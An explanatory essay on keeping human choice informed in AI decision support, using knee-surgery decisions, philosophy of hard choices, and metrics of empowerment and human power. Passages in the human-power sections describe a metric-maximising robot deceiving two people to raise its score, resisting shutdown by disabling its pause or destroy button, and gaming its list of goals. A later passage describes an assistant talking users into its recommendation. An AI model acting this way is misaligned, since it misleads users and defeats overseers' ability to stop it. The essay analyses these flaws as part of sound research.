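# Preserving informed human choice in AI decision support for people with different goals

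## What informed choice requires when people want different things

A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks, filters or recommends options while a person keeps the formal power to decide. Examples include a hospital program that alerts doctors to possible sepsis, a filter that turns job applications into a shortlist, and a chatbot that answers a parent's question about schools. Users rarely see every alternative that exists. The alternatives the system shows them are called the option set. Users make an informed choice if they understand the real options and their consequences, and choose in line with their own goals.

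Some decisions have the same best answer for everyone. If two loans differ only in their interest rate, the cheaper one is better for any borrower, and software can simply recommend it. In a preference-sensitive decision, the best option depends on what the person values, because no option is better in every respect.

Patients with severe knee osteoarthritis, whose cartilage has worn away and who find walking painful, face a decision of this kind. They can have the joint replaced or rely on exercise, weight loss, painkillers and injections. The 2021 umbrella review *Common elective orthopaedic procedures and their clinical effectiveness* found only one randomised trial that compared the two options. After 12 months, patients who had surgery followed by non-surgical care had less pain and better function than those who had non-surgical care alone, but they also had a greater number of serious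 complications. *Surgical and nonsurgical treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* (Laigaard, Maleitzke and colleagues, 2026) adds that both groups improved, that only a third of the non-surgical group had surgery within two years, and that the operation is irreversible. The abstract of *Shared Decision-Making in Total Hip and Knee Arthroplasty* describes whether and when to operate as "highly subjective and discretionary".

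Patients differ on whether to have a knee replaced. HEXI's *Making decisions about knee replacement as an older person with multiple conditions*, a University of Oxford collection of interviews, includes Dorothy, 85, who would have the operation despite the risks ("what have I got to lose?"), and Bridget, 86, who thought it an "unnecessary risk" while steroid injections were controlling her pain. George, 70, could see himself ending up in a wheelchair and called surgery "a no brainer". A surgeon told Dave X that he could have both knees replaced, but he put it off because each operation would lay him up for six weeks, his wife cannot drive, and he did not want her to face her bad nights alone.

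Their knees were not identical, so suppose instead that two patients have the same X-ray, the same pain, and the same odds of relief and of complications, and that both understand those odds. One fears dependence above everything and would accept a real chance of a complication to keep walking, so this patient has the operation. The other can live with pain but not with a mistake that nobody can undo, and decides against it. Both understood the facts, yet software that gave them the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them.

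### Four places where a system can settle a question of value

Whoever builds software for these two patients has to decide which options to list, which consequences to report, how to weigh them, and what to put first. Each decision can involve an unstated judgement about what matters. Existing decision aids for the knee are useful examples because readers can check their makers' judgements on the page. A chatbot has to make these judgements again in every answer.

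An informed choice depends partly on which options are listed. NHS England's decision tools make the options explicit and cover the possible outcomes, "including doing nothing", according to ARMA, a British alliance of musculoskeletal organisations. The Alberta Bone and Joint Health Institute's *Patient Decision Making Tool for Knee OA* has one column for having surgery and one for using other treatments, but Dave X wanted surgery later, which fits neither. *Making decisions with my healthcare professional*, from the British charity Versus Arthritis, covers replacement and keyhole surgery and sends readers who want alternatives to a different leaflet. Laigaard and colleagues report that a GLP-1 drug, one of a class of weight-loss medicines, eases knee pain in obese patients, though evidence is lacking for patients who already qualify for a replacement. Someone has to decide whether listing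 the drug would give those patients a real option or distract them. A patient can ask the doctor about a missing treatment. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses a hiring manager whose software cuts 250 applicants to five or six, and she has no practical way to ask about the rest.

The knee tools also differ in the consequences they report. Versus Arthritis says that about nine patients in ten are satisfied and about eight implants in ten still work after 25 years. It mentions clots and deep infection but not how often they happen. The Alberta institute reports that all or almost all pain is gone within six months of surgery, while a targeted exercise programme reduces pain by about 27%. Confluence Health's *Knee Osteoarthritis* (2016) warns of heart attacks and death, then quizzes readers on how many patients in 100 will have a serious complication within three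 months. Dave X might have got most from one line in the Versus Arthritis leaflet, which says that most people can drive again after about six weeks. Mobility and activity are also different outcomes, and somebody who hopes to take up hill-walking again needs to know about activity. Versus Arthritis says that mobility usually improves after surgery, but *Effects of total knee arthroplasty on symptoms, function and activity* cites studies in which physical activity usually did not rise significantly.

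Weights are easier to hide, and a small change in them can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a program scores each option from 0 to 10 on relief and on safety, then combines the two as *w* × relief + (1 − *w*) × safety. Give surgery 9 for relief and 4 for safety, and give going without surgery 5 and 9 (the numbers are invented). With *w* at 0.6, surgery wins by 7.0 to 6.6. With *w* at 0.5, it loses by 6.5 to 7.0. The medical facts are the same in both cases, but a user who sees only "surgery recommended" cannot tell that the advice depended on a 0.1 difference in the weight. In a 2025 talk reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, the philosopher Ruth Chang said that designers commonly assign weights, look at sample outputs, and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable to them. Confluence Health instead asks patients to rate, from 0 to 10, how much each reason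 matters to them.

Finally, the order in which treatments are tried sets a default. Versus Arthritis advises that people should usually think about surgery only after several months of simpler treatment. That is defensible, since a patient can stop exercising but can't undo a knee replacement. But waiting is a much greater burden for someone who is losing the ability to walk than for someone who fears surgery. George's physiotherapists had insisted that he would be all right if he kept up his exercises, and he later wondered whether he had "kicked the can down the road".

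People can also be penalised for departing from some defaults. The NarxCare system predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Buijsman and colleagues note that doctors who prescribe more than it advises are labelled overprescribers and risk losing their licences. The threat of these penalties takes away much of doctors' real power to decide, even though they formally keep it.

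### Competence and authenticity

Even a fair list can leave its reader worse at choosing. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own, and they divide it into competence and authenticity. Competence is the capacity to reason well about what to do, which within a particular field means making informed judgements. Authenticity requires that the values be the person's own and not the product of distortion or illegitimate influence.

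AI support can damage competence immediately, because AI systems mostly give no sign when they are failing. A radiologist who sees that a patient in an MRI scanner is not holding their breath knows that the image will be poor. The user of an AI recommendation usually has no such cue, so some people follow bad advice and others ignore good advice. Competence can also decline over time. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues cite, students who lost their AI prompts wrote shorter and more generic comments on each other's work, although the experimenters did not follow them for long. In the knee decision, the lack of warning harms the patient more than the loss of skill does, because the patient faces this choice only once or twice in a lifetime and has little skill to lose. A surgeon who relies on the same software every week has more skill to lose.

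Damage to authenticity is harder to spot. Buijsman and colleagues hold that people change their values authentically only if they could, at least in principle, notice the change and judge whether it fits who they are. They cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote about social media with the help of a slanted writing assistant. The writers moved towards the assistant's view and still held some of it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it did not. It is plausible, but still conjecture, that such shifts accumulate over years of use. For example, an assistant that described every treatment in terms of "getting your mobility back" might teach a patient to value mobility above all else. She would then pass any simple test of informed choice, because she would understand the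 facts and choose in line with her goals, even though the software had partly shaped those goals.

Their remedies include warning users when a case looks unlike the system's training data and adding "positive friction", meaning small obstacles that make users stop and reflect. They concede that both still need testing.

### Hard choices

A patient may have the facts, and hold values that are her own, and still be unable to say which course is better. Chang (2017) offers an explanation in *Hard Choices*. Suppose the patient judges surgery neither better nor worse for her than going without, and the hospital then offers a slightly shorter recovery. If the two courses had been exactly equal, this improvement would make surgery the better one. Yet she may reasonably find that it doesn't, in which case the courses were not equal, even though neither was better. Chang concludes that besides better,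 worse and equal, a fourth relation can hold between options that people can compare, and calls it being "on a par". Such options lie in the same neighbourhood of value overall but differ greatly in kind.

One objection is that the patient is merely unsure, and that more information would show her which option is better. Chang replies with cases in which the chooser has the last word, such as which of two desserts tastes better to her now. The same pattern appears there, even though she has nothing left to find out. This reply is weaker for knee surgery, since nobody knows in advance how their own operation will turn out. Other philosophers, including John Broome, attribute hard choices to vagueness. A designer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because on any of these views a ranking of treatments still has to draw on what this patient cares about.

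Chang's theory does add an account of what the patient can do next. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang argues that tossing a coin is a proper response to uncertainty or incomparability, but that the relation between options on a par never by itself permits it. The patient can instead commit to an option by putting her will behind some feature of it, such as the walking that surgery may give back to her. This creates a reason for choosing it that did not exist before. Choices like this also help to make her the person she is. She is free not to commit and may drift into whichever course offers least resistance, which *Hard Choices* counts as rational too.

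A system that chooses for a person takes away the act of committing, even if it picks what they would have picked. According to Cheng, Chang holds that a machine may predict a person's commitment but cannot make it for them. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she compares the result to a life spent always obeying well-meaning parents. The career may be perfectly good, but the person who has it is the parents' version of their child. Chang does not oppose machine assistance, and she thinks it futile to forbid machines that decide for people. She proposes that designers build systems that recognise hard choices and hand them back. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that current designs prevent this, because an agent that works by optimising several objectives at once cannot identify options that resist ranking.

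### People who would rather be told

Many patients do not want to make the choice themselves. Toby, 84, told his consultant "I'm in your hands", as he had before his heart operations. Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, arguing that people should sometimes welcome machines that relieve them of a decision and the responsibility for it.

People may also choose badly because they are misinformed. Patient Care, a medical trade publication, reported a 2006 Canadian study of disabling arthritis in which patients willing to consider a joint replacement were four times as likely to have one as patients in similar health who were unsure or unwilling. Earlier research had attributed much of the unwillingness to misperceptions about when the operation is appropriate. A refusal based on a false belief is not an informed choice, and a system that accepts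 it without addressing the belief does not help the patient. Researchers have since run a trial of a decision aid for this operation. Willingness can also change. *Change in willingness for surgery and risk of joint replacement* followed 55,059 people after an education and exercise programme and found that knee patients who had become unwilling were 17% less likely to have had surgery at five years than those willing throughout.

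These are real difficulties, but they call for different answers. A false belief is a reason to correct the belief and leave the person's goal alone. Wanting to be told what to do can itself be an informed choice. Mary, who is 78 and has an irregular heartbeat, planned to follow her surgeon's advice on conditions that she spelled out. She would have the operation if he thought she would benefit and saw no undue risk to her heart. If he had misgivings, she said, "I'll live with my knee". She had decided what mattered to her and left the medical judgment to him. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that giving up autonomy in one task can increase it overall, as when a programmer lets an assistant write code and builds more as a result, though they worry much more about people losing control over decisions and values.

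The reply covers Mary well and Toby fairly well, since he knew what he was handing over and to whom. It does much less for somebody who asks a chatbot "should I have my knee replaced?" without indicating what they care about. They have delegated the weights along with the facts, probably without noticing, and the software will supply some weights anyway. For that delegation to count as informed, the person would at least need to know that the answer depends on a value judgment, and be able to take back that judgment and make it themselves.

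### Which goals count

A system that serves people's own goals needs some account of which goals to serve. A goal should be the person's own, in Buijsman and colleagues' sense of authenticity, and should not depend on a factual mistake the person would want corrected. It need not be wise or widely shared, so Bridget does not have to justify her dislike of risk.

Harm to other people limits which goals a person can commit to. In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that nobody can will themselves a reason to maim or murder, because some reasons exist independently of the will and constrain it. She does not work out where lesser harms begin to count. The knee decision is well within the limit because the pain and complications fall mainly on the patient, but it also affects others. Dave X had his wife to think of, and Laigaard and colleagues include costs to society among the factors that bear on when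 to operate. The patient and the surgeon should weigh these effects, which do not justify software overruling the patient's goal.

The hiring manager's case is different because her choice harms the applicants she rejects, even though she may sincerely prefer people who resemble her current staff and fully understand what that means. Chang's talk included a hiring algorithm that compares CVs with those of current employees, and so marks down applicants merely for being demographically different. Designers have good reason to refuse to serve such a goal. They should refuse openly, on the applicants' behalf, because burying the refusal in the ranking would add another hidden weight. Formal measures of freedom, which score people by the goals open to them, also require someone to decide first which goals count.

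## How to measure whether choice has grown or shrunk

The simplest test of whether a system has widened someone's choice is to count their options before and after. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) shows that ranking sets by their number of options follows from three assumptions that look harmless. Sets with a single option rank equally, because none of them offers a choice. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which offers more freedom.

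Treatments for a bad knee show the problem. Surgery alone ranks equally with injection A alone. If injection B, a second brand of the same drug, is added to both sets, they must still rank equally. A patient choosing between surgery and an injection therefore counts as having exactly as much freedom as one choosing between two brands of the same injection. Repeating this step makes all sets of the same size rank equally, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

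The assumption to drop is the one about adding the same option, because how much injection B adds depends on the options the patient already has. One fix is to group similar options and count the groups, but someone then has to decide which options are similar, and the grouping can't reflect degrees of similarity. Counting also ignores quality, as the economist Amartya Sen objected, so three terrible treatments score as high as three excellent ones. In *Freedom, Opportunity & Wellbeing*, Foster therefore considers counting alongside rules based on the person's preferences, and looks at ways to combine them.

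David Kreps, another economist, dealt with near copies in a 1979 theorem about the preference for flexibility. A patient might have to register today with a clinic that offers only exercise or with one that offers exercise and surgery, without knowing how bad her knee will be next year. Kreps proved that anyone who never prefers a smaller set of options, and who meets one further consistency condition, ranks sets as if adding up the value that each of their possible future selves would get from its favourite option in the set. A second brand of the same injection gives no future self a better favourite, so it adds nothing. But the calculation requires knowing how much every future self would value every option.

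Sen's own capability approach focuses on what a person can actually do or be, rather than on the list of options. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he compares an affluent person who fasts with a destitute person who starves. Both eat too little, but the affluent person could choose to eat. Dave X, whose wife cannot drive, had the same options on paper as a patient with a neighbour who drives, but the operation was much less available to him. Counting his options would not show this difference. Capability is harder to quantify than a list of options, since someone has to decide which doings and beings count.

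### Influence without goals

Computer scientists took another route, and measured how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005 under the name "empowerment". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what the agent later senses:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

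Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later state, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is their mutual information, which is the number of bits someone learns about the action by seeing the later state. If a dial has eight positions and each lights a different lamp, the person turning it has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ = 8. If the lamps light at random whatever the person does, the person has none. The maximum runs over every way the person might choose their actions, so the measure describes what they could do rather than what they actually do.

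The formula contains no goals, which makes it attractive for an assistant that does not know what its user wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used it to train a coding assistant. They had a language model estimate how predictable each stretch of text was in human-written programs. They then trained the assistant to complete only the longest stretch that stayed above a threshold of predictability, so that it would stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. It also made 38% fewer suggestions. The method's weakness is that text is predictable if most people would write it, so a programmer who wants something unusual in a conventional place will still get the conventional completion.

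Worse, a measure that leaves out goals can favour an interface that blocks them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with four possible goals and three moves. One interface gives this person seven switches unrelated to the goals and blocks every route to the goals themselves. Each move can flip one switch or none, so three moves allow 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. Another interface freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals for certain. It allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three moves or reach none. A system that maximises empowerment therefore picks the first interface.

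This is the problem of near copies again. A chatbot would score well if it let a patient adjust the tone, length and layout of its advice, even if every version recommended surgery.

Empowering one person can also disempower someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to maximise a simulated user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the set-up.

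### A score built from goals

The human power metric in Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) scores how many different goals a person could reach, and how reliably, without requiring anyone to know which goal the person has. A goal is a set of situations in which the person would have what they want. For Bridget, who thought surgery an unnecessary risk, this could be every situation in which she is getting around without an operation.

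For each possible goal *g*, the designer computes a goal-attainment capability *C*. If the present situation already satisfies the goal, *C* = 1. If the story has ended without it, *C* = 0. In every other case,

*C*(now) = γ × the average of *C*(next),

where the average covers the situations that might come next if the person were pursuing *g*, and γ is a discount factor below 1. *C* is therefore the probability of reaching the goal, marked down a little for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in exactly three steps has *C* = 0.9³, or about 0.73.

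Individual power *I* then combines the capabilities for all the possible goals:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, with ζ greater than 1.

This example uses ζ = 2 and ignores delay. A person who can reach either of two goals for certain has *I* = log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. A person who can reach any of four goals, but each only with probability one half, has *I* = log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both people would have 1 bit, so ζ sets how much weight reliability gets relative to variety.

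Most of this formula follows from Heitzig and Potham's axioms. The score must not depend on what the goals are called, and it must rise smoothly with each capability. Comparisons between two situations must not depend on a goal that is equally attainable in both, and a goal that nobody can reach must make no difference. Together, these conditions imply that the score is an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal. Heitzig and Potham also require that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score, which makes each term curve upwards.

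A delay that shrinks every capability by the same factor must leave the ranking of situations unchanged, and only powers and logarithms of *C* meet this requirement. Logarithms and negative powers diverge at zero, which is the capability for any unreachable goal, so the terms must have the form *C*^ζ with positive ζ. The outer logarithm comes from requiring that power add up across independent decisions. Someone who independently chooses a medical treatment and a school for their child has one combined goal for every pairing of a treatment goal with a school goal. The sum over these pairings is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns that product into an addition.

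The axioms allow a family of formulas for *C*, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest. They suggest ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. Complete control over *k* outcomes then gives log₂ *k* bits, and having no influence over *k* equally likely outcomes gives −log₂ *k* bits.

The calculation doesn't use the person's actual goal. The system needs only a list of possible goals and a model of what people do when they pursue each one, and it adds up the results. Injection B opens no goal that injection A did not, so *I* correctly stays the same. But *I* does reflect a treatment missing from a leaflet. Suppose three goals matter in Dave X's case, with invented capabilities of 0.8 for quick pain relief, 1 for never having an operation, and 0 for having one later, when somebody can help at home. His *I* is log₂ 1.64, or 0.71 bits. If listing delayed surgery raises the last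 capability to 0.8, his *I* rises to 1.19 bits.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents an earlier version of the theory and includes a simulation. A robot shared a small grid with a simulated person who wanted to reach a particular square behind a locked door. The robot did not know which square, and its list of possible goals included every open one. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Opening the door made many squares reachable, so the robot did not need to guess which one the person wanted. The result is only a proof of concept, because the simulated person in training followed the same behaviour model that the robot's score relied on.

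### Menus, confirmations and commitments

A system that maximises channel capacity would show as many distinct options as it could. Heitzig and Potham derive a limit. Suppose a menu has *k* options, each of which satisfies a different goal, and the person sometimes picks the wrong one. A number β describes how accurately they choose: the option they want gets weight e^β and every other option gets weight 1. Their chance of picking the right one is

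*p* = e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1).

Each of the *k* goals then has capability *p*, so *I* = log₂(*k* × *p*^ζ). A longer menu raises *k* and lowers *p*. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives 1/*k* = ζ/(e^β + *k* − 1), and rearranging gives

*k* = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 2 and ζ = 2 the answer is 6.4, so the best whole number is six.

| Options on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power *I* | Empowerment |
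|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

By this measure, twenty options leave the person barely better off than two. But the result doesn't justify building a six-item menu, because the best size depends heavily on the model's parameters. If β is 3 instead of 2, the best menu has 19 options, and if ζ is 3 instead of 2, it has about three. The model also treats every wrong pick as worthless, although a parent's second-favourite school is usually still worth something to them.

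Human error alone does not produce the limit. Suppose people's goals are spread evenly over all twenty options. The full menu gives everyone a 28% chance of getting what they want. The six-option menu gives six people in twenty a 60% chance and the rest no chance, which averages 18%. The shorter menu scores higher only because setting ζ = 2 gives more weight to a few dependable goals than to many undependable ones. Experimenters have separately and directly tested whether real people choose worse from longer menus.

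Asking for confirmation works in a similar way. Suppose a person wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The system acts only after *k* matching answers in a row (one order and *k* − 1 confirmations) and starts again if they conflict. More confirmations catch more errors but take more time. With γ = 0.99, the capability for either goal is 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. (The 2025 version concluded that it should ask twice, because its formula did not discount the time spent on the successful round.) The system still obeys eventually, because otherwise the person could reach neither goal.

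The calculation assumes that each error is independent of the last. That is reasonable for mis-taps on a screen, but not for false beliefs. A patient who wrongly believes that a knee replacement lasts only five years will give the same answer however often the system asks.

Commitments raise power because people can plan around them. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that can do task A or task B, and a person with two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who chooses accurately can get either task for certain, and the score is 1 bit. If the robot just does A, the score is 0 bits. If it privately decides what each button will do and leaves them unlabelled, the person has to guess, each goal has probability one half, and the score is log₂(2 × ¼) = −1 bit. The metric therefore scores an uninformed choice below no choice at all, which is the closest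 it comes to measuring informed choice.

### Whose list of goals, and whose model of people?

The metric removes near-duplicate options, but near-duplicate goals can still inflate the score. Suppose one system can deliver only pain relief and another can deliver only the avoidance of surgery. With these two goals on the list, both systems score 0 bits. If someone splits pain relief into four goals (for walking, stairs, gardening and sleep), and the first system can deliver any one of them on request, its score rises to 2 bits while the other system's stays at 0, although nothing has changed for any patient.

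Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that lists of goals are prone to this kind of distortion, by mistake or by manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising the score can itself game the choice of goals. One proposed remedy is to drop the separate list and treat every possible state of the world as a goal. The designer then no longer picks the goals directly, but still influences them by choosing how to describe the world. For example, a model detailed enough to record the seven useless switches would count every setting of them as something a person might want.

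The model of human behaviour matters just as much, because capability is what a person would achieve if they tried, and most of those attempts never appear in the data. If few patients who want to manage without surgery appear in the records, the model may underestimate what they could achieve. The option would then seem to be worth little to them, and a system might reasonably stop offering it. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to make the whole approach fail, which they have not yet tested with real people.

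### A higher score from worse-informed people

Even with a perfect list and a perfect model, the score can rise while people's understanding falls. Heitzig and Potham construct a case with two people who can each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each reaches their goal with probability ¾. If only one defects, the defector succeeds for certain and the other with probability ⅓. If both defect, each succeeds with probability ⅙. Someone who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, so if a robot falsely convinces each person that the other will defect, both will cooperate. This deception raises the score because the score gives most weight to whoever has least power, and is therefore higher when the probabilities are ¾ each than when they are 1 and ⅓.

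Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether this deception is a fault, since it happens only when it increases total power. In decision support it clearly is, because neither person made an informed choice and one of them did worse than they would have without the deception, even though both did better than they had expected. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing any gap between what people believe about one another and what the system's model predicts. This would help here, but it would have to be added to the theory because it does not follow from the axioms.

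They also concede that a system built on the metric might resist being switched off. In one of their calculations, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves its pause button working only if the chance of someone pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven. It disables the button that would destroy it unless it estimates that almost nobody will press that button. The system's incentive to stay on grows with its estimate of its own usefulness. Keeping control of a decision includes being able to stop using an adviser, so designers would have to guarantee that ability separately.

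### Inferring the goal instead

The main alternative is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. As Ellis and colleagues describe it, a person and a machine act together to maximise a shared reward that only the person knows, so the machine has to infer the goal from what the person does. This is more useful when the person's wishes are clear. For example, a patient who has said three times that she will not have an operation does not need a system that keeps surgery available to preserve her power.

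Heitzig and Potham object that the approach requires a true goal that can be discovered, whereas people's goals change and the same behaviour often fits several goals. Ruth Chang's account of hard choices strengthens this objection, because if a patient makes surgery the right choice for her by committing to it, there was no settled goal to infer beforehand.

The two approaches can be mixed. Heitzig and Potham propose weighting each goal by the system's current belief that the person holds it, and updating the weights as evidence comes in. But suppose one interface always delivers goal A and never goal B, while another delivers whichever goal the person picks with probability 0.9. With ζ = 2, the weighted sums are *w* and 0.81, where *w* is the system's confidence that the person wants A. Once that confidence passes 81%, the system prefers the interface that removes B. Nearly one person in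 five might still want B at that point, and they would lose it without being asked. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum weight for every goal, so that no amount of evidence leads the system to remove an option completely.

### Measuring systems already in use

These scores depend on what people would achieve if they tried for other goals, so nobody can calculate them from a log of past sessions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a substitute that an auditor could compute, which estimates how much one can learn about a user's goal from the outcome of a session. If software sends every knee patient to surgery, the outcomes provide no information about the patients' goals.

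The auditor needs two numbers: *P*, the share of sessions in which users got what they were after, and *q*, the share that would have done so by chance. The outcomes then reveal at least

*P* log₂(*P*/*q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *q*)) bits.

With four equally common goals, and sessions that each satisfy exactly one of them, *q* is 0.25. The formula gives 1.37 bits out of a possible 2 if 90% of users reach their goal, and zero if 25% do. The auditor also has to check *P*, because in this example a system that never gave users what they wanted would still score 0.42 bits.

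The method still requires a list of goals, and users have to say which one they had, preferably before the system advises them. If they said so only afterward, an assistant that talked patients into wanting whatever it was about to recommend would score very well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against training a system on this number, since rewarding the system for a high score would corrupt the measurement.

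## How to choose which options to show when goals are unknown

Designers of decision-support systems have to choose which options to show before they know what the user wants. They usually start by removing dominated options. An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining options form the Pareto set.

*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) lists 14 ways of delivering a batch of takeaway orders, each with a total cost and an average delivery time. Two of the plans take 30 minutes, but one costs €101,000 and the other €100,000. Anyone who cares only about cost and speed can ignore the more expensive one. Comparisons like this rule out four of the 14 plans. The remaining ten include a plan that takes 40 minutes and costs €5,000.40 and one that takes 49 minutes and costs €5,000. Both stay because one is faster and the other is cheaper,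 though hardly anybody would make customers wait nine minutes longer to save 40 cents.

The set also grows quickly with the number of criteria. If 1,000 schools had unrelated, random scores, an average of seven or eight would be undominated on two criteria, and about 157 on five. The set is smaller if schools that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and larger if the criteria conflict. Either way, it can easily be too large for a parent to read through.

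A filter can safely remove dominated options only if its criteria include everything that matters to someone. Suppose it compares two schools on exam results and travel time, and drops the one that is worse on both. If that school is the only one with step-free access, the filter has removed the best option for a child who uses a wheelchair. *A linear programming approach to inverse planning in Gamma Knife radiosurgery* makes the same exception for radiation treatment, advising against ever settling for a dominated plan unless something outside the formula matters. But a designer can't solve this by listing every criterion that anyone might care about, because an extra criterion usually enlarges the Pareto set and, exact ties aside, never shrinks it. It is safer to keep the removed options searchable and use another rule to choose the few to show on screen.

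### The best list can leave out the best single option

One such rule is to maximise the expected utility of selection (EUS), which is the average value a person gets from a set of options when they pick their own favourite from it. For a set *S*,

EUS(*S*) = Σ *P*(*g*) × (the value of the best option in *S* to a person with goal *g*),

where the sum runs over the goals the user might have and *P*(*g*) is the probability of each. (If *P*(*g*) is instead the share of a population with each goal, the same sum can score a small portfolio of policies for a group.)

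Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of user. The first values option A at 10 and option B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 10. Both value option C at 6.

| Options shown | First kind of user gets | Second kind of user gets | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and C | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the system can show only one option, it should show C. Many recommenders fill a longer list with the options that have the highest average value, which here gives C and either A or B. But the best pair is A and B, even though C is the best single option.

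Ranking does even worse when the top options are similar. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, use an example with four laptops. Half the customers edit video and want only speed, and the other half travel and want only battery life. Two laptops are middling in both speed and battery life but have the highest average value, 0.55. Showing both gives an EUS of only 0.6, because the second adds little to the first. Showing the fastest laptop and the one with the longest battery life gives 1.0. EUS works like Kreps's measure of flexibility, but with possible users instead of possible future selves.

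### Why the best list is also the best question

A list of options can also serve as a question, because the user's pick reveals something about their goals. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proves that, among all lists of a given length, the one with the highest EUS is also the most informative question. A system can therefore show options that the user will probably like, without adding others whose only purpose is to tell users apart.

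Here, a question's value is how good the system's single best recommendation will be, on average, after it hears the answer. Before asking anything, the system's best recommendation is C, worth 6. If it asks the user to choose between A and B, the answer shows which kind of user this is, and the system can recommend something worth 10. Asking about A and C is equally informative, since a user who picks C must be of the second kind and should get B. But as a list of options to choose from, A and C are worth only 8. The best list is always among the most informative questions, though other questions can tie with it.

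The proof has two parts. First, a list is worth at least as much when used as a question as when used to offer the user a final choice, because the system can always recommend the option the user picked. Second, a designer can turn any question into a list worth at least as much by collecting the option the system would recommend after each possible answer. Users who choose from this new list themselves do at least as well as they would if the system chose from it for them. For example, the question about A and C produces the list A and B. So no question can be worth more than the best list.

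A system that follows the theorem can give users more control over the conversation because it doesn't need to question them before showing anything useful. They can stop at any round and choose one of the options shown. The system also never needs to ask about made-up options, because a list of real ones is at least as informative.

The theorem assumes that the user wants exactly one item, so it does not cover a researcher who will combine two methods. It also considers only the next question, and planning several questions together might work better. Both values depend on the system's own probabilities, so if those are wrong about its users, the system can produce a list that is actually low on both.

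In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that people always pick their favourite. Viappiani and Boutilier relax this assumption in two ways. In the first, every option other than the favourite has the same small chance of being picked by mistake. The theorem still holds if the system is allowed to show fewer options than the maximum. In the three-option example, if people pick wrongly with probability *e*, showing A and B is worth 10 × (1 − *e*). When *e* is above 40%, this is less than 6, the value of showing C alone, so the system should show only C.

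The second version is more realistic because it makes mistakes more likely between options of similar value. The best list may then be worse than the best question, but only by a limited amount. For a pair, the shortfall is at most a small difference in value, one at which people would pick the worse of two options 43% of the time.

### Finding a good list quickly

A database of 187 flats contains about 1.8 billion possible lists of five, so checking them all is impractical. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) estimated that with 506 options, an exhaustive search would take two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best list. A greedy algorithm took 0.93 seconds. It starts with the best single option and keeps adding whichever option raises the EUS most. In the three-option example, it picks C and then A or B, and ends with 8 out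 of a possible 10.

The greedy method's guarantee comes from diminishing returns. An option adds less to a long list than to a short one, because users may already have something they like as much. Adding all *k* options from the best possible list to the current one would close the whole gap in value between them, so at least one of those options must close at least 1/*k* of the gap by itself. The greedy method always adds the option that closes the most, so after *k* steps at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the original gap is left. As long as no option has a negative value and people pick without error, the greedy list is therefore worth at least 75% of the best one for pairs, and at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%, where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718) for lists of any length.

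In simulations with the 187 flats, the greedy method did almost as well as an exhaustive search, and found the simulated user's best flat after 10 to 15 choices between pairs. When the simulated users made errors, its lists were most valuable with eight options, and their value fell slowly as more were added. The guarantee covers only the average over possible goals, so a list that meets it can still contain nothing suitable for some users.

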